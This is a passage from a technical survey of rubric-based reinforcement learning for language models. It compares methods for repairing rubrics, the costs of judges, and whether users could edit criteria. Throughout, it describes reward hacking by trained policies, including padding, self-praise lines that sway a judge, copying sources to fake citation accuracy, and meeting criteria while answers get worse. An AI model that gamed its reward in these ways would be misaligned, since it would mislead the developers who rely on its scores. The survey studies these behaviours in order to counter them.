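
| Policy | Before training | Direct rubrics | Best rival | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
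| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

These results are useful because GPT-4.1 compared whole answers without the rubrics, and the adjustment removes much of the benefit of padding. The policies also had the highest average scores on HealthBench's hardest conversations, which are scored using physicians' criteria.

However, the training was probably too short to show whether RubricArmor prevents reward hacking. It lasted about 47 updates (three passes through 2,000 prompts, with 128 prompts per update). In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, even the policy with the weak judge kept improving on HealthBench for about 200 steps. The directly written rubrics also improved all three policies on this measure, so RubricArmor had no decline to prevent.

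### Testing each new criterion

Repairs that only add missing criteria can leave unnecessary ones in the rubric. Unnecessary criteria dilute the ones that matter and can reward padding. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), by a largely overlapping team, therefore checks whether meeting each proposed criterion makes an answer better.

Suppose the user asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a model proposes the criterion that an answer should check the options in at least two separate steps. The system makes two pairs of answers:

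- It writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it doesn't. Removing both steps leaves only "Answer: (C)", so the comparing model prefers the original.
- It writes the best answer it can that breaks the criterion, then edits it to comply. The answer "29 is the only option not divisible by 3" is already a sound justification, and splitting it into two steps doesn't improve it.

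The system accepts a criterion only if the answer that meets it wins both comparisons, so it rejects this one. It would have accepted the criterion based on the first comparison alone, because deleting content to make an answer fail a criterion usually makes the answer worse, even if the criterion is pointless.

Yang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for comparing answers instead of training a policy with each rubric. Suppose training produces a policy that always satisfies the rubric and otherwise stays as close as possible to the starting model. That policy writes the answers the starting model would write, except those that fail the rubric, so comparing the starting model's passing answers is equivalent to comparing trained policies. But reward hacking breaks this assumption, since the policy may satisfy the judge without satisfying the rubric, or change in ways that the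 rubric doesn't require.

There is good evidence that a model can pick the better of two rubrics more accurately by comparing answers written to satisfy them than by reading the rubrics themselves. In one test, a model added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then picked the version it judged better. On HealthBench, it chose correctly 40% of the time when it read the rubrics and 91% when it compared answers.

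On the same nine sets of answer pairs, the finished rubrics from Rubrics on Trial were right 79.24% of the time, compared with 76.01% for *Chasing the Tail* and 71.07% for direct rubrics. With only the pair that starts from a compliant answer, accuracy was 76.11%. These figures don't show that Rubrics on Trial is better than RubricArmor, because the two experiments used different generators. Rubrics on Trial also came first on 13 of 15 measures when its rubrics were used in training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with them had a length-adjusted win rate of 38.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.7% for the best rival.

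### Finding new criteria in the policy's own answers

Before training, a model can only predict which tricks a policy will learn. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) instead adds criteria during training, based on the policy's answers. At each training step, the current policy and a *control* each answer a prompt eight times. The control is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and writes new weighted criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It then merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. The judge adds these to the original rubric when it calculates the reward for that step.

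One of the paper's examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric requires only a mention of limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, another adds an unnecessary detail about solubility, and both earn full marks. A model that compares them could write a criterion that rewards the first addition or discourages the second.

The example also shows how this method could reward a false statement. The researchers present the first addition as a desirable quality that the rubric overlooks, but it is false because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. They prove that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, but the proof assumes that every criterion already in the rubric is correct.

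They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts with human-written rubrics and compared several ways of adding to the rubrics. The universal requirements in the table are the ones Viswanathan and colleagues used.

| Criteria | Score on held-out human rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
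| Human-written | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| With universal requirements added | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| With criteria from single answers added | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| With criteria from pairs added | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The last row uses the previous step's policy as the control. Criteria from pairs raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 after adjustment for length. The human-written rubrics alone did not improve the length-adjusted win rate. The universal requirements did about as well as the new criteria on that measure and worse on the others.

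Rezaei and colleagues didn't include the new criteria in the held-out rubrics, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the results, so the policy couldn't score well just by satisfying criteria written during training. In a separate experiment on science and mathematics prompts, the score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% to 38.1%, or about four more correct answers out of 198.

Comparing two answers can't reveal a fault they share. If the control is the previous step's policy, answers could grow a little longer at every step without any comparison showing much difference. Using the starting model as the control should make this drift easier to detect, yet the two controls gave similar results.

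### Keeping the criteria that separate answers

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for information and write research reports with citations. For most prompts, a rubric generator first searches the web and writes criteria from what it finds, and these stay in use throughout training. At each step, the generator also reads several of the model's reports and writes new criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or facts missing from the rubric, and negative ones penalize bad habits such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate. Shao and colleagues discard most of these new criteria because keeping them all would soon make the rubric unmanageable.

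After each step, the system removes any new criterion on which every report got the same score. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of the reports' scores and keeps the highest-ranked ones. With four reports, the standard deviation is 0.5 if two meet the criterion, 0.43 if three do, and zero if all four do.

This keeps the criteria that GRPO can learn from. But once the policy stops copying, the criterion against copying no longer separates reports, so the system drops it and the policy could start copying again. A high standard deviation may also come from inconsistent verdicts like those Yin and colleagues found, rather than from real differences between reports.

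Basing rubrics on search results and updating them during training both seem to help. In a 500-step experiment with fixed rubrics, the model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with search-based rubrics, 55.6 with rubrics written without a search, and 54.8 with one general rubric. In longer runs, removing the evolving criteria lowered the average by up to 2 points, and the gap grew as training continued. The benchmarks use rubrics that humans wrote or checked and that were not used in training.

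### Rewording and reweighting criteria

MetaRubric, which Fan and Yoon introduced in October 2026, tries to stop the judge from giving credit for something an answer doesn't contain, a problem that the evolving criteria in *DR Tulu* don't fix. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1: whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. In the example about checkups after a stent, the answer that never asks where the patient lives earns nothing for that criterion if the judge notices the omission when giving the second score.

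MetaRubric also pairs each prompt with a version in which one important fact is different, such as a patient's age, and each version has its own criteria. At the end of each stage of training, it makes two changes to the rubrics:

- It gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often. The weight of each group of criteria is its base weight times e^τ, and τ changes by η × (the group's failure rate − the average failure rate). If η is 0.5 and the policy fails 60% of a group when the average is 40%, τ rises by 0.1 and the weight by about 11%. Limits keep an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one.
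- It rewords an unclear criterion. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". MetaRubric accepts the new wording only if it brings verdicts on held-out answers closer to those of a reference panel, and if a separate check finds that the original requirement hasn't changed.

The second safeguard keeps the rubric from drifting toward whatever the policy already does. It also prevents MetaRubric from adding requirements that the original rubric lacked.

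Fan and Yoon report that MetaRubric made large gains on PubMedQA, with accuracy 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than GRPO with a fixed judge. PubMedQA asks yes/no/maybe questions about medical research, so scoring it doesn't require a rubric. But other training algorithms also achieved most of that gain. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 70.0% with GRPO, 76.6% with a GRPO variant called DAPO, and 76.8% with MetaRubric. On HealthBench's hardest conversations, another variant, Dr. GRPO, was slightly more accurate than MetaRubric with Qwen3-4B (13.3% versus 13.0%). Each result comes from a single training run.

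Comparing versions of MetaRubric is more informative. The Qwen3-4B policy's HealthBench score was 3.2 points lower without the changes to wording and weights, and 1.2 points lower without the checks for content and evidence.

### When rewards stop being comparable

Changing the criteria makes it hard to tell whether a policy is improving. Suppose an answer meets five of six equally weighted criteria and earns a reward of 0.83. If the generator then adds two criteria that the answer fails, the same answer earns 0.63. A change in reward may therefore reflect stricter or easier criteria rather than a change in the policy.

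GRPO can still work when rubrics change during training, because every answer in a group is scored with the same rubric. But a developer can't use the reward to decide when to stop training or which version of the policy to keep. Those decisions need a fixed test, such as the held-out human rubrics Rezaei and colleagues used. Shao and colleagues found that higher training rewards didn't necessarily mean better results on their benchmarks.

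The final rubrics may not be the best ones for training a new model. When Fan and Yoon trained a new copy of Qwen3-4B with MetaRubric's final rubrics, it scored 9.0% on HealthBench's hardest conversations, compared with 8.8% for the starting model. Ordinary GRPO with the original rubrics reached 10.6%, and the full MetaRubric method reached 13.0%. Criteria that suit the mistakes a model makes late in training may be a poor guide at the start. A developer who wants to inspect or reuse the rubric behind a trained model would therefore need the whole sequence of changes.

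### Hiding criteria at random

Yang and colleagues at Scale AI, a different team from the one behind RubricArmor, leave the criteria unchanged. Their method, Rubric Dropout, hides a random share of a rubric's criteria at each training step, usually 30% or 50%, and calculates the reward from the rest. A policy that has learned an easy way to game one criterion gets no reward for it on steps where that criterion is hidden.

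The same criteria must be hidden for every answer in a GRPO group, because otherwise one answer could beat another only because its remaining criteria were easier. With a shared selection, hiding criteria doesn't change which answers GRPO favors on average, but it makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer's advantage comes from a criterion with a weight of 4, and another's comes from four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both advantages average 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The researchers treat this as an intuition, not an established explanation of their results.

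The researchers added dropout to the Qwen3-8B training in which the scores GPT-4o-mini gave had kept rising while a stronger judge's fell. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for medicine, on HealthBench's hardest conversations, and for science, on ResearchQA's research questions. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late | Science: peak | Science: late |
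|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Peak scores are similar with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slows the decline. Even with half the criteria hidden, the science policy lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have worked better than continuing with dropout, although a developer would need a stronger judge to find the peak. Hiding 60% of the criteria lowered the late medical score to slightly below the score without dropout.

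Hiding one criterion has little effect if another rewards the same thing. If two criteria both reward clear writing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Grouping criteria with similar wording and hiding them together further improved the late scores at every model size.

Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. Its late medical score was 27.0%, lower than with no remedy, perhaps because answers differ most on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. The same problem could affect *DR Tulu*, which also favors criteria with varied scores, although it keeps writing new criteria.

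### Adding criteria against known tricks

If developers already know a form of reward hacking, they can penalize it in every rubric. For example, some policies have learned to praise their own answers with lines like "The following advice is the most relevant", which can lead a judge to rate the advice as relevant. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria to the reward to counter this kind of reward hacking. The criteria are the same for every prompt, since self-praise is a problem whatever the user asked.

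At Meta, He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick using these criteria, a rubric generator trained on experts' rubrics, and a judge trained on human verdicts. The share of responses that met every criterion on their benchmark rose by 6.7 percentage points. Experts wrote the benchmark's 1,645 prompts and rubrics, so the test didn't depend on the model-written criteria. The gain reflects the whole method, though, and much of it may come from the trained judge.

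A fixed list can't cover tricks that nobody has seen. It also relies on the same judge that missed the trick to apply the new criteria correctly. That may be easier when a criterion is explicitly about self-praise.

### Which failures can each remedy catch?

The remedies address different weaknesses, and researchers tested them in different ways. The last column of the table lists the evidence that depends least on the criteria used in training.

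| Remedy | Can catch | Can miss | Most independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chasing the Tail* | Ties between very good answers | Mistakes that strong models rarely make | Experts' criteria in health and finance |
| RubricArmor | Bad answers that a model can think of in advance | Tricks that only the policy discovers | Comparisons of whole answers |
| Rubrics on Trial | Unnecessary criteria | Requirements that no model proposes | Comparisons of whole answers |
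| Online elicitation | New differences between the policy and the control | Faults that both share | Comparisons of whole answers; multiple-choice questions |
| *DR Tulu* | Outdated facts and visible bad habits | Faults in every report | Human-written or human-checked criteria |
| MetaRubric | Vague wording and credit for missing content | Requirements absent from the original rubric | Accuracy on PubMedQA |
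| Rubric Dropout | Tricks that rely on one criterion | Requirements absent from the rubric | A stronger judge on other benchmarks |
| *AdvancedIF*'s extra criteria | Known tricks | New tricks | Experts' criteria |

Comparing whole answers is especially important because Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers can satisfy more criteria and still get worse. The stronger judge in the Rubric Dropout test also used a rubric, so it may have missed such declines.

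Even the comparisons of whole answers used models as graders. For RubricArmor and Rubrics on Trial, GPT-4.1 graded policies trained with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The two models may share some of the weaknesses that a policy learns to exploit. A more convincing test would train a policy for several hundred steps with repaired rubrics, then ask people to compare its answers with the starting model's.

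## What does it cost to write and grade criteria for every prompt?

A developer pays once per prompt to write a rubric, but pays for grading on every response. When a model writes the rubrics, grading usually costs far more than writing. Writing can cost more when experts do it or when a model revises each rubric many times.

### Counting the calls

Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset has 20,166 prompts with an average of 7.5 criteria each, and the policy generates 16 responses to each prompt. The table shows the number of model calls for one pass through the data.

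| Task | Calls per prompt | Calls per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rubric | 1 | 20,166 |
| Score responses with a reward model | 16 | 322,656 |
| Grade all criteria in one call per response | 16 | 322,656 |
| Grade four fixed criteria, one per call | 64 | 1,290,624 |
| Grade 7.5 criteria, one per call | 120 | 2,419,920 |

These calls differ in cost. A generator must produce a whole list, while a judge may need to produce only one word, and a reward model generates no text. But even if writing a rubric cost ten times as much as a single verdict, it would add only about 8% to the cost of 120 verdicts. A second pass through the data would reuse the rubric but need another 120 verdicts.

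If the judge grades against the whole rubric at once, as in Gunjal and colleagues' most successful method, the total cost is much lower and writing the rubric accounts for a larger share of it.

A fixed list averaging 7.5 criteria would need the same 2.4 million verdicts. The fixed list that Gunjal and colleagues tested needed less grading only because it was shorter. Prompt-specific criteria therefore take extra work only to write and check, and that work is small if a model writes each rubric in one call and nobody checks it.

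### Four days of grading, three hours of training

DPO needs fewer grades than GRPO because it can learn from two responses per prompt and reuse their grades throughout training. Grading still took the most compute in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. Viswanathan and colleagues needed almost four days on eight H100 GPUs to grade pairs of responses to 130,000 instructions, while training a model on the results took about three hours on the same kind of hardware.

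Much of that time went into repeated scoring, since a judge with 72 billion parameters scored every criterion 25 times. The researchers then kept only the 40% of pairs whose responses differed most on at least one criterion, so most of the grading was for pairs that the policy never trained on.

They measured how long grading took with fewer scores:

| Scores per criterion | Hours on eight GPUs | GPU-hours |
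|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 256 |
| 5 | 40 | 320 |
| 10 | 72 | 576 |
| 25 | 92 | 736 |

Going from 3 scores to 25 took less than three times as long, probably because the judge can read a response once and then write several short scores. Using 5 scores instead of 25 saved more than half the time. Performance dropped mainly on FollowBench, where models trained with fewer scores did significantly worse on constraints on content and on the situation described in the prompt. The checklists had helped most with content constraints, so using fewer scores reduced one of their main benefits.

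### Expensive and cheap judges

Newer judges have made grading much cheaper. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the cost of grading HealthBench responses, which averaged 11.6 criteria each. The last column shows their prices multiplied by the 96,000 responses in one of their 100-step training runs.

| Judge | Criteria per call | Cost per 1,000 responses | Cost per training run |
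|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | $133.20 | $12,787 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | $99.70 | $9,571 |
| Gemma 4 31B | up to 3 | $0.77 | $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | up to 3 | $0.45 | $43 |
| gpt-oss-20b | up to 3 | $0.08 | $8 |

Most of the difference in cost comes from the price per token. Opus cost 296 times as much as Gemma 4 26B but used only 3.9 times as many tokens. Grading several criteria per call also lowers the cost, because the judge processes the conversation once per call instead of once per criterion. When both models graded up to three criteria per call with little reasoning, Opus used 1.44 times as many tokens as Gemma. This implies that Opus used roughly 60% fewer tokens than when it graded one criterion at a time.

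Grading doesn't have to take far more compute than training, even with a long rubric. Gemma 4 26B, running on its own hardware, took about half a GPU-second to grade each response, or 14 GPU-hours for the whole run. Training the 8-billion-parameter policy took about 24 GPU-hours. Viswanathan and colleagues also used about 24 GPU-hours for training, but 736 for grading.

Policies trained with the cheap judges performed well. On HealthBench's hardest conversations, Qwen3-8B scored 16% before training and 34% after training with either Gemma model. It reached 32% with Grok 4.20, which cost about ten times as much as Gemma 4 26B. Across medicine, law and finance, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average one percentage point below those trained with the best judge in each test. However, Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, so a developer choosing a judge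 in advance might not do as well.

Some cheap judges made policies worse. When Qwen3-8B judged a policy that started from the same model, the policy's score fell from 16% to 8%, even though Qwen3-8B's verdicts agreed with those of three frontier models about as well as Gemma 4 26B's did. With LFM2 24B, a much less accurate judge, the smallest policy's answers shrank to about one token. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that changing the judge affected the trained policy even when the rubric stayed the same. A developer may need to pay for trial runs, because checking a judge's verdicts beforehand won't reliably show how well it trains a policy.

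It's also unclear how long into training a cheap judge remains good enough. Plesner and colleagues didn't specifically test for reward hacking, and their medical runs lasted about 100 steps, whereas the decline in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment came only after step 200. Cost also kept Plesner and colleagues from training a policy with Opus or GPT-5.5 as the judge, so they couldn't measure what those judges would have added.

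### Training a small judge

A judge can use even less compute if it doesn't write anything. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B a prompt, a response and one criterion. They then trained a simple classifier, which they call a *probe*, to predict GPT-4o's verdict from the numbers inside the network after it had read the text. They did not change the language model itself.

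The same model's written verdicts on science answers matched GPT-4o's poorly, with an agreement score of 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.84 for the probe. The small model evidently contained information about whether a response met a criterion, but its written verdicts didn't reliably reflect it.

Xie and colleagues then used GRPO to train two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the science rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. The probe judged one copy's responses, and Qwen3-8B judged the other's by writing out its verdicts.

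| | 1.7B probe | 8B written verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Total judging time | 2.3 hours | 25.0 hours |
| Total training time | 8.9 hours | 11.2 hours |
| Policy's rubric score (0.232 before training) | 0.643 | 0.594 |

The probe cut judging time by about 90% but total training time by only 21%, because judging calls ran in parallel and the policy still had to generate answers and be trained on them.

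The probe was trained on 3,766 GPT-4o verdicts on 500 responses, which cost about $2.43. At the same price per verdict, one pass through Gunjal and colleagues' medical data would cost about $1,560. But a probe may need new labels for each subject. A probe trained on science scored 0.72 on medical criteria, compared with 0.78 for one trained on medicine.

The policy scores also come from GPT-4o, and the probe was trained to imitate GPT-4o's verdicts, so the scores may partly reflect GPT-4o's biases. Two other checks are reassuring. Members of the research team, who didn't know which model had written which answer, preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained model in 72 of 100 cases, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Neither check compared the probe-trained policy with the one trained by the larger judge.

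*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate a 32-billion-parameter one and to grade the whole rubric in a single pass. For Gunjal and colleagues' data, single-pass grading would take 16 calls per prompt instead of 120. Pan and colleagues found it less accurate with ordinary judges, but training a judge specifically for it may recover some of the lost accuracy.

### What experts' time costs

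Cheaper judges don't reduce the cost of having people write the criteria. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *ResearchRubrics* that their benchmark of 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria took more than 2,800 hours of human work. One expert drafted each prompt and its rubric, a second sent back comments until satisfied, and a third made a final review. The total averages about 28 hours per prompt, or slightly more than an hour per criterion, but it covers the whole benchmark, so the criteria alone took less.

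At an illustrative wage of $50 an hour for the experts, each prompt would have cost about $1,400. If each criterion took an hour, the roughly 150,000 criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' medical data would take one person more than 70 years of full-time work.

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 legal and financial professionals, who produced 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria. A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and in a later check, independent experts agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were valid. The collection is large for expert-written rubrics, but Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset has 18 times as many prompts.

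Having a model elaborate on experts' criteria doesn't seem to be a good shortcut. When Sharma and colleagues tried it, agreement between judges and people fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, where 1 is perfect. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement slightly.

Expert-written rubrics may not be worth the expense for training. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained with physicians' rubrics did no better than one trained with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers. Experts' time might be better spent writing trusted reference answers, which also have other uses.

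Another option is to derive one set of criteria from a small number of expert judgments and apply it to every prompt. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this at the investment company Vanguard for a model that rewrites search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria, such as whether a rewrite kept the important names and dates, and used them for about 79,000 training questions.

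Adding these criteria to an automatic measure of search quality raised the share of questions with an answer among the top three results from 71.9% to 74.0%. The method takes no more expert time for a million prompts than for a thousand, but it doesn't reduce grading. With eight rewrites per question, one pass still requires about 632,000 judge calls. Four criteria may be enough only because good search queries have so much in common. *Health-SCORE*'s 29 shared criteria also save experts' time, but a model still has to select the relevant ones for each prompt.

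### The price of revising a rubric

Repairing model-written rubrics adds calls that the simple count doesn't include. Each round of RubricArmor has about six steps that need a model. If each step takes one call, the maximum of seven rounds takes 42 calls per prompt. That is more than the 16 calls needed to grade a group of responses with the whole rubric at once, but a developer makes the repair calls only once per prompt.

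Revising rubrics during training adds computation each time a prompt comes up. Rezaei and colleagues' method compares eight pairs of answers per prompt, which takes nine extra calls if each pair gets one call and another call merges the new criteria. Grading the policy's eight answers on the roughly eight new criteria takes about 64 more verdicts if the judge checks the criteria one at a time. Generating the control's answers also takes compute.

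### When a user is waiting

During training, no user is waiting for the rubric, and the finished model can answer without one. If a system writes criteria for each new request, perhaps to check an answer before showing it, the user may have to wait. A rubric used to grade 16 responses per pass in training might then be used to grade only one. If the judge applies the whole rubric in one call, writing the rubric goes from one of every 17 calls to one of every two.

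The wait also depends on which steps can run at the same time. Suppose a model takes 10 seconds to answer, the generator takes 5 seconds to write a rubric, and the judge takes 2 seconds to grade.

| Procedure | Total wait |
|---|---|
| Answer without a rubric | 10 seconds |
| Write the rubric and answer at the same time, then grade | 12 seconds |
| Write the rubric first, then answer with it in view | 15 seconds |
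| Answer, write the rubric from that answer, then grade | 17 seconds |

If the answer fails and the model has to try again, another attempt and grading add 12 seconds.

Grading can be fast. In Plesner and colleagues' tests, Gemma 4 26B took 0.8 seconds per response and Claude Opus 4.6 took 1.4 seconds, though Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length, took 30 seconds. These times come from grading in bulk, so a single user's wait could differ.

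Extensive revision is much harder to fit in. RubricArmor's rounds must run one after another, so 42 calls of three seconds each would take about two minutes. Expert review would take too long. A small generator, like the one Liu and Wang trained to reproduce a larger model's reasoning about the task, could shorten the wait, and a fixed list of criteria would need no writing. The quickest way to get new criteria is to write them from the prompt alone while the model answers, but rubrics written this way sometimes make a judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric.

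## Can users be given these criteria as controls?

A user can read a criterion such as "mentions the risks of overcorrection" and decide whether they want it, but they can't change it in a trained model. Training uses the rubric to adjust billions of numbers inside the model, which then answers without the rubric. Suppose the rubrics rewarded advice to see a doctor, as many did in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, and a user who is a doctor finds that advice tiresome. Deleting the criterion from the rubrics wouldn't change the model's answers unless the developer trained the model again.

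Criteria can only work as controls if they are present when the model answers. Researchers have found several ways to ensure this, and most work fairly well. The harder problem is that users wouldn't want to set many of the generated criteria, or couldn't set them sensibly.

### Using criteria at answer time

One way is to have the model check its answer against a checklist and revise it. Cook and colleagues, who developed the TICK method, tried this with checklists the model wrote for itself. Revising raised scores on LiveBench's reasoning tasks by 7.8 percentage points. They also had the model write several answers and kept the one that did best on the checklist, which raised scores by 6.3 points on WildBench, a set of real user requests.

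A more detailed test suggests that a model's main difficulty is knowing what to fix. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems in subjects such as law, mathematics and the humanities, with an average of 9.9 checklist questions per problem. When the researchers told the models which questions their answers had failed, most of the large models scored above 90% by the fifth attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%, a gain of 79.7 points over its first answer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to find the faults itself, it gained only 1.8 points and stayed near 31%.

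Users would probably see smaller gains than these. Models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so a failed question could reveal part of the solution. A checklist written from the user's prompt alone would reveal less. Still, Lee and colleagues found that about 10% of 159,134 real ChatGPT queries asked for a revision.

A simpler method is to put the rubric in the model's instructions before it answers. This helped Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model more than training did. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric generator partly for this purpose. The policy revises its first answer using the generated rubric, and the generator's reward depends on how much the answer improves.

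A developer can also train a model to respond to short instructions based on rubrics. Gallego (2025), in *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, did this with four rubrics for writing style:

1. A strong model receives a task, such as writing a movie review, along with a rubric and a target score. It writes one answer that should score extremely high and another that should score low.
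2. The same model condenses each combination of rubric and target into an instruction of two or three sentences. For a rubric about unconventional writing, the high target becomes a request for fragmented, illogical text, and the low target becomes a request for clear, conventional prose.
3. The two answers form two training examples for DPO. With the first instruction, the strange review is the preferred response. With the second, the conventional one is.

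Each answer is preferred once and rejected once, so the smaller model has to learn to use the instruction rather than always favor one answer.

Gallego trained five models on 900 such examples and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet use the full rubrics to grade their answers to test tasks. The models' scores fell in the requested range (low, moderate or extremely high) 52–68% of the time before training and 76–83% of the time after. The test used the same rubrics and target levels as the training, so it shows that a model can learn a few fixed style settings, but not whether it could follow a rubric written for a new prompt.

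### Sorting one rubric into taste and correctness

A fixed setting, such as a preference for concise answers, keeps its meaning from one prompt to the next. HealthBench's axes, including completeness and communication quality, are also fixed in this way. Generated rubrics are new for every prompt. With an average of 7.5 criteria each, a user who asks 20 questions a day would have 150 criteria to review.

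The weights don't carry over between rubrics either. A criterion with a weight of 0.7 determines 13% of the score in the sodium bicarbonate rubric, but it would determine 35% in a rubric with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. A user who deletes a criterion also makes all the others count for more.

The content of the criteria is an even bigger problem. The table sorts the criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' bicarbonate rubric into matters of taste and matters of correctness.

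| Criterion | Weight | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the standard formula | 1.0 | Correctness | Judging this takes medical knowledge |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents | 1.0 | Correctness | A wrong dose could harm the patient |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 0.7 | Correctness | The values are either right or wrong |
| Shows the calculation that gives 780 | 0.7 | Taste | Some readers want only the result |
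| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit | 0.7 | Both | The explanation must be true, but a specialist may not need it |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | Both | A specialist can see this from the numbers |
| Mentions the risks of overcorrection | 0.9 | Both | A specialist knows them, but leaving them out could be dangerous for others |

Only one of the seven criteria is purely a matter of taste, and it carries 13% of the weight, while the three about correctness carry 51%. A user who asks probably doesn't know that 150 is the right starting dose, so they can't judge whether that criterion should apply. Letting them switch it off would only make a wrong answer more likely.

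The other four criteria all concern how much the answer should explain. A single setting for the amount of explanation would cover most changes a user could reasonably want here, and it would work for other prompts too. The only reason to treat the four separately is that one is a safety warning, which should probably stay even in a short answer.

A rubric for a wedding toast, by contrast, would mostly cover matters of taste, which the user would judge best. But users may still approve a bad criterion because it repeats their own words. The user in *RubricBench* who asked for Java code to handle "all the cases" would probably have kept the criterion that demanded this, although the task was unrealistic.

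### People revise their criteria after seeing answers

On a settings page, people have to decide what they want before they see an answer. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people often can't do this. They gave a tool called EvalGen to nine professionals who build software with language models. GPT-4 suggested criteria for a task, and the participants edited them and graded a sample of the model's outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen then picked an automatic check that agreed with those grades.

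The usual task was to extract up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Participants generally liked the suggested criteria, though they typically deleted some and added one or two of their own. As they graded outputs, five of the nine wanted to add criteria or reinterpret existing ones. Two began by requiring every entity to be a proper noun, then decided after seeing more outputs that it was enough if most were. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes dropped the hashtag from "#Nike" and listed Nike as an entity, and had to decide whether that was acceptable. This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

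People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading outputs. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8, partly because they were still unsure of their own standards.

Users' standards can also change between sessions. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) report in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* that scientists' judgments of AI-generated research ideas drifted between two rounds of rating. A criterion saved as a permanent preference may therefore stop describing what the user wants.

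Human editing can still improve a set of criteria. In a separate test with product descriptions, Shankar and colleagues chose the criteria themselves and compared the resulting checks with a fully automatic system's. Their four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while the automatic system's nine caught 49%, and both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On a medical task, their three checks did as well as the automatic system's five. But two of the researchers had also decided which outputs were bad, so the test favored criteria that matched their views.

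In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) accounted for drift in designing Attune, a tool for scoring large collections of records, such as patient notes or résumés. In an early study, 12 practitioners corrected a model's scores through chat. They struggled to put the changes they wanted into words, and small changes to the instructions had unpredictable effects. Attune therefore compares the records with one another first, derives criteria from the differences, and lets users edit the criteria or drag a record to a different score. Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried it and quickly came to trust the criteria, though this is encouraging only if the criteria were reliable.

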